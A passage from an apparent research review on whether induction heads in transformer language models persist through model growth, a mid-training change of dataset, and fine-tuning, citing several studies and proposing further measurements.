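Kapl and colleagues traced only the final top heads backwards, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so a strong early head whose copies had all lost the induction pattern wouldn't appear in Kapl's plots. Their result shows that early induction heads can last, but not what share of them do. To compare it with Xu's turnover, they would need to list every head that passed a threshold before the first growth step and count how many descendants still pass it.

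Growing a model may also help induction heads persist, because copying spreads an existing induction head into new layers that could otherwise learn something else. At larger ablation fractions, removing induction heads hurt the grown model more than the ordinary one, both in few-shot tasks and in the token-loss difference. Each model was trained only once, so the grown model's advantage could be partly chance, but its strong heads appear every four layers as a direct result of the copying.

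### New data and fine-tuning

None of these studies followed heads through fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on instructions or a specialized task. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in Xu's companion paper that changed the training data partway through. A 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and then for 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, a different web collection.

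The same five heads exceeded the induction threshold before and after the switch, so the overlap was 1.00. Their ratios hardly changed. The share of sinks also stayed at 20.1% (29 of 144 heads).

That result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Both datasets consist of English web text, so the new data did little to push the model to reorganize. The continuation also covered only about 0.5 billion tokens. In Pythia and OLMoE, induction heads faded over tens to thousands of billions of tokens, so half a billion might be too few to show even the changes that happen without new data. Xu notes that code, other languages or a longer continuation might produce a change.

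Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer tokens than pretraining, which would favour stable roles, but its data can differ much more from web text. Tigges and colleagues cite *Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms*, a 2024 study by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues whose title states its conclusion. It examined the circuits that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models use for entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things described in a text. The result is consistent with a model reusing the heads it already has, though it concerns only one ability.

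A more general test would apply Xu's measurements to a model before and after instruction tuning, with several checkpoints in between. It would also need controls for continued training on ordinary text, because some heads would change roles even without instruction tuning. Attention scores alone wouldn't be enough, since OLMoE still depended on head 6:1 after it dropped off the induction list.
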